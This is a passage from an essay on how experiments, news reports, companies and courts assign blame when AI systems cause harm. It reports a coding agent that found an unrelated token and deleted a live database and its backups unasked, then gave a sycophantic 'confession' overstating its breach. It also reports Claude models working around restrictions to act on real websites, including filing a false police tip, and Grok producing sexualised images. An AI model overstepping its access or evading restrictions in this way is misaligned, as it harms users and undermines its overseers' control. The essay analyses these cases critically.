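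These differences are large, but the wording changed along with the events. When the AI chose the method, participants read that it "took the initiative" and "ultimately decided, autonomously". When Henry ordered the hacking, they read only that the AI found security flaws, bypassed protections and moved the money. The events probably account for most of the effect, but the experiment can't show how much the wording added.

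### Adding a developer, and taking the machine apart

Another 160 people read a version that included the AI's developer. In the story where Henry ordered the hacking, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, and the developer released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. Participants gave Henry 88 points of blame, the developer 78 and the AI 49. They blamed Henry more than the developer even though they rated the developer as better able to foresee the harm. This fits the path model, because Henry intended the crime while the developer only failed to prevent it.

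In the story where Henry merely asked for money, the developer had not done enough security testing and received the most blame, with 82 points against 68 for the AI and 36 for Henry. Henry had received 50 in the version without a developer. Adding the developer lowered his rating but had no significant effect on the AI's. Henry's rating fell even though the new version gave people another reason to blame him, since he went shopping and left the AI unsupervised when the developer expected users to watch it.

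However, the evidence for this drop is fairly weak (p = 0.044). The two versions also come from separate experiments with different volunteers, whose average ages were 46 and 38. Randomly assigning people to a story with or without a developer would test the drop more reliably.

Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible even when the AI chose the crime. The results are evidence against a prediction that people will stop looking for someone to blame. They don't answer Matthias's argument that blaming anyone for such harms would often be unjust, whatever the public thinks.

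The last experiment divided the AI into a language model, which planned the steps, and a separate tool, which carried them out. The division made little difference when Henry had ordered the hacking. When he had only asked for money, the tool received 79 points of blame, the language model 70 and Henry 28. In that case, the more technical description came with less blame for Henry, the only person in the story, although one might expect it to direct attention back to people. The description was not purely mechanistic, because it still said that the AI "took the initiative". The same caution about comparing separate experiments applies.

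Participants in these experiments did not have to make their ratings add up to 100. They still blamed Henry less when another party was present, at least when he had not intended a crime. People may therefore treat blame partly as a fixed amount to be divided, although the case of the manager and the dishonest employee showed that they don't have to.

### When the machine cannot be at fault

A court that divides fault for an accident divides a fixed total, and an AI system can't receive a share because it is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied what people do with the blame they would have given to the machine. In their experiment, 199 Americans acted as jurors, each judging two of four invented cases. Each case had a victim, a user and a company that had built and deployed the AI.

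In one case, similar to that of the deleted price list, a restaurant owner shares a server with his neighbour, who owns an electronics shop. The restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website and doesn't mention that the server also holds the shop's files. The AI finds the disk full, assumes that orders older than a week no longer matter and deletes them. The shop loses $100,000. Its owner had twice ignored emails advising him to back up and label his data.

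The jurors first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. Of the 190 who passed a check on both of their cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Jurors gave the AI some fault in 37 percent of judgements about the deleted orders, but in 10 percent of those about a diet plan that had done no harm itself. One juror gave the AI 65 percent for the deletion because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and gave the company no separate blame. Another gave the AI 35 percent but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

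Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the 100 percent again among the other three. Blame leakage occurs when blame first given to the AI passes to the user or the victim rather than the company that deployed it.

Three jurors' answers show how this works. They judged a case in which an author emailed his unpublished novel to an editor, who uploaded it to an AI to get feedback. The company trained the AI on users' files by default, other users managed to extract long passages, and the author lost a $100,000 book deal. All three jurors began with the same percentages and then went different ways:

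| | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All three jurors at first** | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| **First juror, without the AI** | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| **Second juror, without the AI** | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| **Third juror, without the AI** | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first juror gave the AI's whole 15 percent share to the company. The second increased the other three shares in proportion. Those shares added up to 85 percent, so multiplying each by 100/85 gives 11.8, 47.1 and 41.2 percent. The third juror raised the author's and the editor's shares well beyond that. This left the company with less blame than it had at the start, even though the AI removed from the list was its own product.

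If a court reduced the author's compensation by his share of the fault, he could claim $90,000 under the first division, $88,000 under the second and $75,000 under the third.

Whether the second juror's blame leaked depends on where the AI's share should have gone. If a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, the company should have taken all 15 points, and 8 of them leaked. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgements that had given the AI some fault, or 73 percent. It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. If removing the AI should instead leave the other shares in the same proportion, only the third juror's blame leaked. By that measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgements, or 27 percent.

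Most of the jurors counted in the higher figure therefore did something close to scaling up their earlier answers. Both figures also exclude the majority who never blamed the AI. Of all 389 judgements that passed the check, about 18 percent showed leakage by the first measure and 7 percent by the second. Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the changes may be second thoughts. Even so, a victim whose case came before the third juror would lose a substantial sum.

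Nguyen and colleagues also tested the path model, using the jurors' answers on whether each party caused the harm, intended it, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. They compared pairs of parties that had both caused the harm unintentionally. When a juror thought one party met more of the conditions for obligation and capacity, that party received at least as much fault as the other in 84 percent of the pairs, compared with 58 percent if the juror's shares were shuffled at random. When both met the same conditions, their shares were within 10 points of each other in only 37 percent of the pairs. The model is thus fairly good at predicting which party gets more blame, but poor at predicting how much.

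### Does seeing a mind lead to blame?

At the end, the jurors rated how capable the AI systems they use in daily life are of planning, self-control, and feeling pleasure and pain. Jurors who attributed more of a mind to these systems were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the cases, with correlations of 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for feeling. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero, and the margins of error rule out a moderate or strong relationship. However, two thirds of the jurors rated the capacity to feel at zero, which left little variation in that rating to study.

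*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found in three studies that people who perceived a mind in an AI were more likely to blame it for moral wrongs. Two of the studies were experiments that manipulated this perception. The paper also examined whether the company involved escapes blame as a result, and warned that AI could become a scapegoat.

The two results are compatible. Someone may attribute no mind to the chatbot that drafts their emails but considerable mental capacity to an AI described in a story as deceiving a customer. How people think of AI in general may matter less than what they believe about the system that did the harm.

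People may also blame an AI that they themselves describe as a tool. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) had 746 people read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, with another car approaching. An AI assistant in the car was either switched off or gave advice. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. When there was a crash and the assistant had been on, they rated the assistant 47 points higher and the driver 28 points lower than when it had been off. The driver still scored 68 points higher than the assistant.

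When the driver avoided the crash, the assistant's rating was 86 points higher than after a crash, so people gave it more credit than blame. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or only made the steering wheel vibrate, although a voice is a classic human-like feature. In every version, participants agreed that the assistant was a tool.

Longin and colleagues repeated the crash story with 194 people and a warning device that did not use AI. Switching this device on did not significantly change any of the responsibility ratings. The device's own rating fell by 14 points, in clear contrast to the AI assistant's, which had risen by 47. The contrast is less clear for the driver, whose rating fell by 17 points with the ordinary device and 28 with the AI. Still, the label "AI" seems to have been enough for people to give some responsibility to something they called a tool. Insisting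 on the word "tool" may therefore do little to keep blame on people.

In one experiment in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), 209 participants read about an AI that rejected a job applicant. Some read that it rejected her because she lacked experience, others that it did so because she is a woman, and others read no reason. The sexist reason raised blame for the developer and for the firm that used the AI, but not for the AI. In a second experiment, set in a hospital, a patient's death raised blame mainly for the hospital. The best predictor of blame for the AI was whether a participant thought that machines are a suitable target for blame.

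In terms of the path model, people seem to judge a developer or a hospital by what it should have done and could have done. Their judgment of a machine depends largely on whether they go beyond the model's first step when considering it. People who mentioned the AI's developer or user when explaining their view of the AI also blamed the AI less.

### The wish to punish a machine

People who blame an AI may also want to punish it. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021), the oldest of these studies, asked 3,315 Americans about harm done by an AI program, a robot or a person in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants rated the machines 0.54 for awareness of what they had done, but 1.42 for deserving punishment. They rated people who had done the same 1.92 for awareness and 2.41 for deserving punishment.

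Participants thought only that a machine might learn from being punished. They did not expect the punishment to give victims retribution or to deter the machine from causing harm again. They apparently wanted machines to pay for harm, but opposed letting them own the assets they would need to do so. This opposition complicates Leibo and colleagues' proposal that courts could seize an agent's money.

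Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, found very little other research on what the public expects in this area. They warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which victims remain dissatisfied whether the law punishes the developer or the machine. They cite an experiment in which people gave up some of their own money to reduce the payout to a computer that had treated them unfairly, although the participants later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer.

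People's wish to punish a machine doesn't show that it deserves punishment, but the wish may still affect accountability. If victims feel that switching off an agent has settled the matter, they may put less pressure on the company to explain itself.

### The person nearest the machine

People can also blame the wrong person without first blaming the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish, in a 2019 article on human-robot interaction, called this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator nearest to an automated system is held more responsible for its failure than they should be, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

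Suppose a bank's software agent prepares 600 payments a day and a clerk must approve each one. At 30 seconds each, this takes five hours. One day the agent prepares a payment to a fraudster, and the clerk approves it. If the bank blames the clerk for carelessness and never examines how it designed the job, the clerk is in a moral crumple zone.

Nguyen and colleagues say that their idea of blame leakage resonates with Elish's, but blame leaks only if somebody first gives it to the AI and then has to take it back, whereas the clerk's manager may never have thought of blaming the agent. Leaked blame can also reach a victim who never used the system, such as the author whose novel leaked, while an operator such as the clerk had at least some control over the outcome. The two ideas overlap when the AI's share of the blame passes to its user.

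Carro and Lagnado's participants gave the developer more than twice as much blame as Henry, even though he was the person nearest to the AI and had left it unattended. They did not treat him as a crumple zone, but they had just read that the developer had neglected its security tests. The clerk's manager may have no such information about the firm that built the agent, or may have reasons not to look for it.

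### Invented cases and online volunteers

In all these experiments, participants read invented cases that specified who did what. The bank hack case, for instance, included the statement that "investigations confirmed" the AI's part. After a real accident, people often have to judge before anyone has established the facts, and the companies involved may dispute them.

All five of Carro and Lagnado's experiments use the bank hack, so their results also may not hold in other settings. Studies of other settings have produced conflicting results even on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study of driving in which people blamed automated drivers less than human ones when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

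The volunteers who acted as jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study were not typical citizens. All had a university degree and had completed at least 100 earlier studies on the same website. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 gave up, many perhaps during a screening test on arithmetic and legal concepts. Those who stayed judged the cases alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. Lima and colleagues' 2021 study has stronger sampling, because they repeated it with 244 people chosen to match the population and found the same pattern.

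Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, had 48 people in Japan play a game for money with a human, a robot and a computer, and judge who was responsible for their actual results. The partners chose at random, and the players always earned less than they had been led to expect, without knowing whose choices were to blame. Players who thought the robot was more able to plan and act were less inclined to see it as the cause, perhaps because they doubted that a capable partner had made the mistake. Those who thought it was more able to feel held it more responsible. Neither pattern appeared with the computer. When nobody knows who caused a failure, people may therefore blame a machine less, and themselves more, if they think it has a capable mind.

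## How companies and news reports describe incidents, and how to describe them better

In those experiments, the researchers told participants who had done what. After a real incident, most people learn this from the companies involved and from news reports, and the writers often have to choose their words before anyone has established the facts.

### Counting anthropomorphic language

News headlines about computing research tend to be more anthropomorphic than the research itself. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, measured this with a program that needs no list of suspect words. It takes a sentence about a system or a model, hides the word for it, and uses a language model to estimate which pronouns could fill the gap. The score is

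A = ln(P_human / P_non-human),

where P_human is the total probability of pronouns such as "he" and "she", and P_non-human is that of pronouns such as "it". Suppose the program hides "the system" in "the system must decide whether to admit the job", and human pronouns get a probability of 0.06 and non-human ones 0.02. The ratio is 3, so the score is about 1.1. A score of 0 would mean that both were equally likely. In a random sample of the researchers' sentences the average was −3.28, which favours "it" by about 27 to 1.

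Cheng and colleagues applied the program to about 600,000 summaries of papers in computer science and statistics from 2007 to 2023. Scores rose over time, and papers about language models scored higher than the rest. The headlines and opening lines of nearly 14,000 news articles that cited these papers scored higher than the summaries, but their scores did not rise significantly. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) later counted the summaries with at least one sentence in which a human pronoun was the more likely choice. The share of such summaries grew from 34 percent in January 2023 to 40 percent in December 2024, and reached 48 percent among papers that mention large language models.

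This method scores a sentence's wording, which may not reflect what the writer believes. One of Cheng and colleagues' high-scoring examples is a news sentence that says language models "don't actually think" and tend to make things up. A sentence crediting DeepMind with making AI models that can mimic human cognition scored low, presumably because it presents the models as a company's product.

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) counted a narrower category, sentences in which AI appears as a thinker or a speaker. They used software to label AI's role in each sentence that mentions it, in 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites. The articles covered the six months before and the six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers found 190 such sentences before the launch, or 3.22 percent of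 all sentences that mention AI, and 1,011 after it, or 2.33 percent. The share fell, but general news readers would still have met such sentences far more often, because the sites published over six times as many articles about AI.

More than a fifth of the earlier sentences came from a single trend, in which an image generator showed what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age. Two people classified samples of the sentences by hand and agreed on only 60 to 65 percent of them. The one with a background in computer science tended to see ordinary technical terms where the social scientist saw stronger anthropomorphism. The software also misses some phrases. It counts "the AI said" but not "the AI agent said", because it looks for the term "AI" standing almost alone.

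Inie, Zukerman and Bender look for a wider range of anthropomorphic wording in a 2026 study of scientific texts, news articles and company blog posts. As Glessmer (2026) explains in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, they sort this wording into eight categories: thought, emotion, communication, products of thought (such as "skills"), human roles (such as "tutor"), names and pronouns, biological metaphors (a model "consumes" data) and verbs that make the system an agent (ChatGPT "helps"). Under this classification, "assistant" is anthropomorphic even in a sentence about the company that sells the product.

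Readers may also pick up anthropomorphic language from articles. Hou and colleagues had participants describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading articles. Those who read the alarming ones about AI's dangers used more anthropomorphic language afterwards.

All these methods count mental words or human-like roles. None records whether a sentence also names the people who may be held accountable, so a rise or fall in anthropomorphism doesn't show whether writers are leaving those people out. Finding out requires reading accounts of particular incidents.

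### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a software agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation management software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder described the deletion the next day in a post on X that millions of people viewed.

According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details didn't match. It searched for a token, a kind of digital key, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send one command to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, which deleted the database and the backups stored beside it within nine seconds. On Saturday morning, car rental firms had no record of the customers arriving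 to collect cars. Railway recovered the data the following day from its own separate backups.

Crane wrote that the agent had decided to delete the data "entirely on its own initiative". This is plainly an intentional description, but most of the post is about companies. Crane called the incident a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a failure in how Railway stored backups, and said that the story was not about one bad agent. Several people and companies had controlled something that could have prevented the deletion:

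| What made the deletion possible | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| The agent's safety rules were only written instructions | Cursor and PocketOS |
| A token lay in a file that the agent could read | PocketOS |
| The token, created to manage web addresses, could also delete data | Railway designed the tokens, and Crane created this one |
| A command sent by a program deleted data at once, with no confirmation | Railway |

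The headlines mostly mentioned the agent and left out the companies. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of such events, lists a Tom's Hardware headline in which the tool "goes rogue" and a PC Gamer headline in which the AI "cheerfully admits" what it did. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) called Cursor "the digital culprit", though it also reported that Crane blamed "systemic failures". OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributed the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision".

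Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is more informative. It explains that someone who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a program that sent the same command did not. Railway has since added the delay for programs. Abdelwahab also conceded that the page for creating tokens didn't make clear which kind to choose. Crane wrote that every Railway token was all-powerful and that users had been asking for narrower ones for years, but Abdelwahab wrote that narrower ones already existed. An investigator would need to settle this disagreement, because it determines whether PocketOS chose badly or had no better choice.

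Within a few lines, Abdelwahab said that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" and that it was a "next word predictor" that did what such machines do. The second description is mechanistic but explains very little, because a next-word predictor could equally well have stopped and asked Crane for help. This description also makes the deletion sound inevitable.

In the post's title, "Your AI wants to nuke your database", the word "your" shifts the fault away from Railway at least as much as "wants" does. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes a statement in which Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, similarly referred to a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a token with full permissions, without saying who granted it. Alongside this excuse, the same sentence gave part of the explanation by admitting that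 Railway's older interface lacked the delay.

A case from eleven days earlier suggests how much the choice of subject can matter. On 13 April, another Railway customer used the same deletion command and lost a live database. The customer wrote in the support request *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, "I deleted the wrong one". A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. A hurried person had run into the same missing delay as the software agent, but this exchange had no discussion of an agent's supposed character to distract from it.

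Naming people and companies doesn't help if the writer names the wrong ones. Leib's article for ABC News described Cursor as Railway's product, which would make one company answerable for both the agent and the deletion command. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributed the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to the live system. According to Crane, nobody made that decision, and the agent found a token that Crane had created for a minor purpose without knowing what else it could do. That may still have been careless, but it is a different mistake from choosing to give the agent access.

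### What the "confession" is evidence of

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data and published the reply as a confession, describing it as "the agent on the record, in writing". The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, that nobody had asked it to delete anything, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given.

Parts of the reply can be checked against other evidence. The command to Railway survives, and Crane confirms that nobody requested a deletion. The agent's statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment is much harder to verify, because the agent wrote it only after Crane asked for an explanation. A record of the same guess in the logs from before the deletion would be better evidence. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* sensibly advised readers to be skeptical of such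 details, since some of them came from the chatbot itself. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* noted that agents run on the same obsequious models as consumer chatbots. A model that tends to agree with users may admit to more than it did when a user is angry.

The reply seems to overstate the breach. The safety rule it quotes forbids destructive git commands, which alter the saved history of a program's code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a database through a hosting company is not a git command. According to the reply, the deletion was far worse than anything the rule mentioned, and a sensible employee would also have taken the rule's purpose to cover it. But the rule as written had a gap, which Cursor and PocketOS could have closed. A reader who accepts that the agent broke every rule has less reason to ask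 whether the rules were adequate.

Euronews turned the confession into an apology. The text that Crane published contains several admissions but no apology.

### An apology written on request

In late December 2025, people on X began using its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of women and children so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Elon Musk's company xAI built and runs Grok. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported estimates that Grok had created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

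On 1 January a message appeared on Grok's account that began "Dear Community", expressed deep regret for an image of two young girls, and stated that xAI was reviewing the matter. A user had asked Grok to write the apology, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out, and xAI had not posted it. According to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026), Reuters, Newsweek, the Daily Beast, CNBC and other outlets then ran headlines in which Grok had "apologized" and was "fixing" its safeguards.

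Some outlets reported this fact but still used the misleading verb. NewsNation's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* mentions the user's request in its second paragraph, which many people who saw the headline will not have read.

Grok's account also published an opposite message, which dismissed the complaints with "It's just pixels" and suggested that critics log off (Orland, 2026, *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images*). A reporter who treated the first message as Grok's position would have had to explain why the second was not.

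Techdirt objects that Grok cannot apologise because it has no sense of what is happening. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, by the privacy campaign group EPIC, argues more generally that generative AI is not aware of any message it is trying to convey. Both may be right, but the headlines would have been misleading even if Grok could feel regret, because it had no authority to speak for xAI. The promise of a review was a factual claim about what xAI was doing, and nobody at xAI had made it.

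User Mag's *Is anyone going to take accountability* reported that xAI itself answered press enquiries only with an automatic message, "Legacy media lies", and that Musk had not apologised and was still promoting the image generator. In Bovens's terms, journalists acted as a forum by questioning the actor, xAI, which refused to answer. The headlines reported an expression of remorse instead of this refusal. Orland argued that letting Grok act as its own spokesperson gives "an easy out" to the people who built it without suitable safeguards.

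xAI had a lot to explain. The newsletter *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* noted that twelve current and former workers had told Business Insider the previous September that they regularly encountered child sexual abuse material while working on Grok, and that xAI had filed no reports of such material in 2024 with the American centre that collects them.

Many readers still blamed Grok's developers. International Business Times' *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors* quotes users who said so in replies to Grok. Governments soon reacted too. Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, reported their reaction within days, and PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* later described how Musk was forced to restrict the image generator. This fits the experimental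 finding that wording alone has little effect on whom people hold responsible. The headlines did their damage by misinforming people about whether xAI had responded.

Ars Technica, by contrast, began its headline with "xAI silent", which described the company's conduct. The article's first sentence describes Grok as "admitting" to the images, but attributing a mental act to Grok did little harm there because readers had already seen that the company was silent.

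### "Unintended actions" and "rogue" agents

Companies can also choose words that sound too mild. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on cases in which its model Claude acted on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

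Anthropic did not intend these actions, so "unintended" is accurate, but the word also fits an email sent to the wrong address. In most of the cases the report describes, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. People who have to predict what the model will do next need to know this, and they can't learn it from "unintended model actions". *The Business Times* used the harsher word "misbehaviour" in its headline, which at least suggests that the model did something it was not supposed to do.

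The best argument for a word like "rogue" is that it distinguishes a program that fails at its task from one that finds a way to do something nobody told it to do. An engineer who hears that an agent "malfunctioned" may look for a broken part, find none, and put the agent back to work, whereas one who hears that it "went rogue" will want to know what else it can access.

Critics of the word "rogue" worry that it implies no one else was at fault. A bank that blames its losses on a "rogue trader" suggests that its controls were sound and that one bad employee evaded them. The phrase "rogue customer AI" likewise suggests that Railway's controls were sound. Brookings similarly argues that saying a model "decided" something leaves responsibility more ambiguous than saying a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations.

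Both sides can be right, because "rogue" implies three separate things: that nobody ordered the action, that the agent got past a limit, and that the people in charge had taken reasonable care. In the PocketOS case, the first is true. The second is only partly true, because the agent violated its written instructions but Railway's system accepted the token as valid. The third is what Crane and Railway were arguing about. A writer who has evidence for only the first can write that nobody asked the agent to delete the data, which is just as alarming but doesn't clear anyone of blame.

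Anthropic's case is simpler in one respect. The company had built the model and was running it for its own purposes, so it could not shift responsibility to a customer. Its ability to suspend the model's internet access shows that it had also been providing that access. According to Fortune's report on the false tip, the Philadelphia police objected most to the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, which they called "unacceptable". The words "rogue" and "unintended" do not describe that delay, and Anthropic was responsible for detecting and reporting the tip however the model's behaviour is described.

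Technical terms can also mislead when people use them in two senses at once. In a 2026 paper, Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni argue that this happens with terms such as "agent" and "hallucination", which have a narrow technical meaning and a broader human one. They call it "strategic polysemy" in the abstract, which appears in Language Log's *“Basically pleasant bureaucrat” vs. “Sexy murder poet”* (2026). A company can sell an "agent" to customers who imagine a capable employee, then fall back on the technical meaning when the agent deletes their data.

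### Advice on wording

The most detailed advice comes from critics of anthropomorphism. Bender and Inie recommend describing AI systems by what people use them to do. They prefer to call a model "good for" a task rather than "good at" it, because "good at" suggests that the model has a skill. They accept that accurate technical descriptions often mean little to ordinary readers, but think that journalists and researchers must still find clear wording that doesn't mislead. In June 2026, they published a follow-up guide in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. In a passage quoted by onfocus' *Buttondown on How to talk about AI*, they object to names such as "tutor" and "co-creator" because these describe what developers might wish they could build.

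Glessmer lists some replacements that Inie, Zukerman and Bender suggest. "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT", an "answer" becomes an "output", and a model's "mistakes" become "errors". Cheng and colleagues similarly prefer "the model's performance is poor" to "the model struggles". They also propose that researchers disclose in their papers what they did to minimize misleading anthropomorphism.

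Brookings focuses mainly on laws and official documents. It recommends using verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for systems, keeping "decide" for a person or institution whose act has legal or material effects, and naming each organisation involved. Instead of "AI verifies identity", an agency could name the contractor that uses a face-matching program and state who developed the program, what data they trained it on and what threshold counts as a match.

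Naming each organisation would have improved nearly every account of PocketOS. The advice to make people the subject of the sentence is harder to apply. "The students used ChatGPT" works because the students wanted what they got. "Crane used Cursor to delete the database" is false, and it would make Crane, who lost the data, seem responsible for destroying it. Bender and Inie's approach suits tools that do what their users ask, but in many of the incidents people most want explained, an agent did something its user had not asked for.

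Inie, Zukerman and Bender also allow writers to choose a verb that implies less agency, for example by writing that Cursor "output a deletion command". This is true and blames nobody unfairly, but it omits the most important fact about the incident, which is that Crane had not asked for the deletion.

Mental words are also hard to avoid because people now use them to operate these systems. Cheng and colleagues call this a double bind. Researchers worry about anthropomorphic language, yet models often perform better when the user tells them to "think step by step" or imagine being someone. PocketOS's agent apparently had an instruction, in capital letters, never to guess. Explaining how that instruction failed would be hard without the word "guess" or a similar one.

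### Rewriting one sentence

A shortened version of Crane's description can serve as a starting point:

> The agent ran into a login problem and decided on its own initiative to delete the database.

"Decided" is the kind of word that Brookings would keep for people. A writer who simply removed the mental language might produce this:

> After a login error, the software sent a valid deletion command, and the server removed the database.

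Every verb is now mechanical and active, and the sentence is accurate. But it still leaves out who wrote the software's instructions, who created the token that made the command valid, and who designed a server that deletes a live database without requiring confirmation. It also omits something that the first sentence included, so an engineer who read only this version might fix the login details and consider the problem solved.

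"Decided on its own initiative" carried a prediction. If something blocks this agent again, it may look for another way to continue, including ways that nobody has mentioned. One incident is thin evidence for such a tendency, but PocketOS or Cursor could test it by giving the agent another blocked task in a safe copy of the system and leaving a spare token in an unrelated file. A writer can keep the prediction by describing the behaviour behind it:

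> When a login problem blocked its task, the agent searched for another way to continue, found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the database, which nobody had asked it to do.

"Searched" is still an intentional word, but it tells readers what to expect and what to check.

This version still leaves out the people and companies. The next sentences can add who set the instructions, the access and the confirmation step:

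> Cursor and PocketOS had given the agent written rules against guessing and against some destructive commands, but the rules did not mention databases. PocketOS had left the token where the agent could read it. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also gave full control of the company's Railway account. Railway's system carried out the command at once, although people who deleted data through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

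The claim that the rules did not mention databases is based only on the one rule quoted in the agent's reply, so a careful reporter would ask to see the full instructions before printing the claim. The reporter would also ask Railway whether Crane could have chosen a token with narrower permissions. The reporter would know to ask about both only because the passage says who controlled what.

The result is far longer than the original sentence and won't fit in a headline. But a headline can still include one mental word and one human decision, as in "Agent trying to fix login error wiped car rental data; host required no confirmation".

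## How courts, regulators and statutes treat the claim that the AI did it

Unlike a newspaper reporting an incident, a judge has to decide who pays for it. The judge can't order an AI system to pay, because it is not a legal person, which can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. If the defendant says "the AI did it", the court still has to identify a person or company whose conduct is legally relevant.

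This would be easier if courts needed to know only who had caused the harm. Many rules also depend on what someone intended, knew or should have foreseen. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for California legislators, distinguishes three kinds of civil liability:

- For intentional wrongs such as battery, the victim must show that the defendant acted on purpose. Courts often infer this from the defendant's conduct and what the defendant presumably knew.
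- For negligence, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, created an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm, and so caused the injury.
- Strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, applies to certain products, dangerous animals and abnormally dangerous activities.

The bookkeeper misled by the agent that hid a missing file would have trouble proving fraud or negligence. If nobody at the developer meant to mislead her, it is hard to show that a person committed fraud, and if nobody could have foreseen the agent's message, it is hard to show negligence. Proving that the agent itself intended to deceive her would still not give her anyone to sue.

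### A chatbot's advice about a refund

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's reply, people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but the reply linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused a partial refund. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

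In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers could decide all of this without asking what the airline's chatbot knew or meant. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.

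The ruling became famous for a different passage, in which Rivers wrote, "In effect, Air Canada suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The words "in effect" are important because Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. That argument would also have covered a human employee in a call centre, so it did not depend on treating the chatbot as a person.

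Later accounts omitted this distinction. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), another briefing for California legislators, reproduces a news report in which the airline itself called the chatbot a separate legal entity. The best-known example of a company blaming its AI is therefore based partly on a tribunal's paraphrase of the company's position.

Rivers used an intentional description when he wrote that the chatbot "suggested" Moffatt could apply later, but he still held the airline liable because he treated the chatbot as part of its website. The case was easy, though, because Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked and relied on contract terms without producing them. A company that could show careful testing might have had a better defence to the negligence claim.

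### What the programmer knew

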